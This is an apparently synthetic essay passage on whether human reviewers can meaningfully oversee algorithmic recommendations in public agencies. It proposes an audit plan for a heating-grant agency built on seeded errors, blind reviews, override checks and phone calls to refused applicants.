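Reviewers do catch some errors, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did, which weakens the claim that oversight can't work. Their success seems to depend on conditions that an agency can control, such as access to independent information, so a policy that required those conditions would be better than one that only required a human reviewer. This supports Green's demand for evidence, because nobody can tell whether an arrangement works by reading its description.

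Approval in advance also misses later drift. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of errors in a trial may catch 30 percent three years later, after a software update and two rounds of staff cuts. The agency would then hold a public certificate for a form of oversight that no longer existed. Green's proposal needs either an expiry date for approvals or continuing measurement with consequences for poor results.

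Measurement also partly answers the second step, since an agency that had to publish its error-catch rate could hardly defend a tool by pointing to a reviewer who caught one error in ten. But the agency would probably choose the seeded cases, and easy ones would raise the rate it published. A bad tool with an impressive oversight score might be even harder to challenge than one with no score, so someone outside the agency should design the test. A high catch rate still wouldn't show that the agency should be using the tool, because reviewers can catch 80 percent of a model's departures from a policy that is itself unfair.

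### A minimal plan for one agency

Suppose a state agency gives emergency grants to people who can't afford to heat their homes. It receives 10,000 applications a quarter, and a model recommends "pay" or "refuse" for each. Six reviewers make the decisions. Reading an application properly takes 15 minutes, so reading a quarter's applications takes 2,500 hours.

The agency starts its change log before the model goes live and keeps all its records for as long as it uses the model. Each quarter, the state auditor, who doesn't manage the reviewers, seeds 82 wrong recommendations. Half recommend refusing someone who qualifies, and half recommend paying someone who doesn't. The auditor reports the two kinds separately because ICE's officers accepted one kind of recommendation and fought the other, and an average could hide the same pattern here. The reports are annual because, with only 41 cases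 of each kind per quarter, a quarterly comparison would reliably detect a fall from 80 percent only if the rate dropped to about 51 percent.

The software also hides the recommendation from reviewers for 200 randomly chosen files a quarter. A senior officer decides the same 200 without seeing the model's recommendation or the reviewer's decision, so the agency can estimate how often each is wrong. Hiding the recommendation should add no time, because reviewers are supposed to read every file. If those files take much longer than the others, reviewers are probably not reading the others in full.

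The senior officer also reads 100 of the quarter's overrides, which makes the override log much more useful than the override rate alone. About 19 in 100 overrides were mistakes among the careful reviewers described at the start of this section, compared with about 90 in 100 among the careless ones.

The agency decides in advance what it will do about a bad result. If reviewers catch 54 or fewer of the 82 seeded errors, it removes any preselected answer from the screen and cuts the daily caseload until the rate recovers. It also publishes the figure. It does not discipline individual reviewers over their own scores, because each sees only about 14 seeded files. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors on average would still catch nine or fewer of 14 about 13 percent of the time. Reviewers who feared punishment would also have a reason to share tips about which files were seeded.

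All of these checks depend on what is in the file. If the application form has no question about a broken boiler, the model, the reviewers and the senior officer will all miss it. So each quarter a caseworker phones 30 refused applicants, chosen at random, and spends half an hour asking each one about their circumstances. Thirty calls are too few to estimate precisely how many refusals are wrong, but they could reveal a kind of mistake the agency didn't know to look for.

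The auditor spends about half an hour preparing each seeded file, or 41 hours in total, and reviewers spend about 20 hours reading them. The senior officer needs 75 hours and the caseworker 15. The total is about 150 hours a quarter, or 6 percent of the time the agency needs to read its files properly. If the agency can't spare that, it could drop the hidden recommendations first, which would save 50 of the senior officer's hours. It should keep the change log, the seeded cases and the phone calls.
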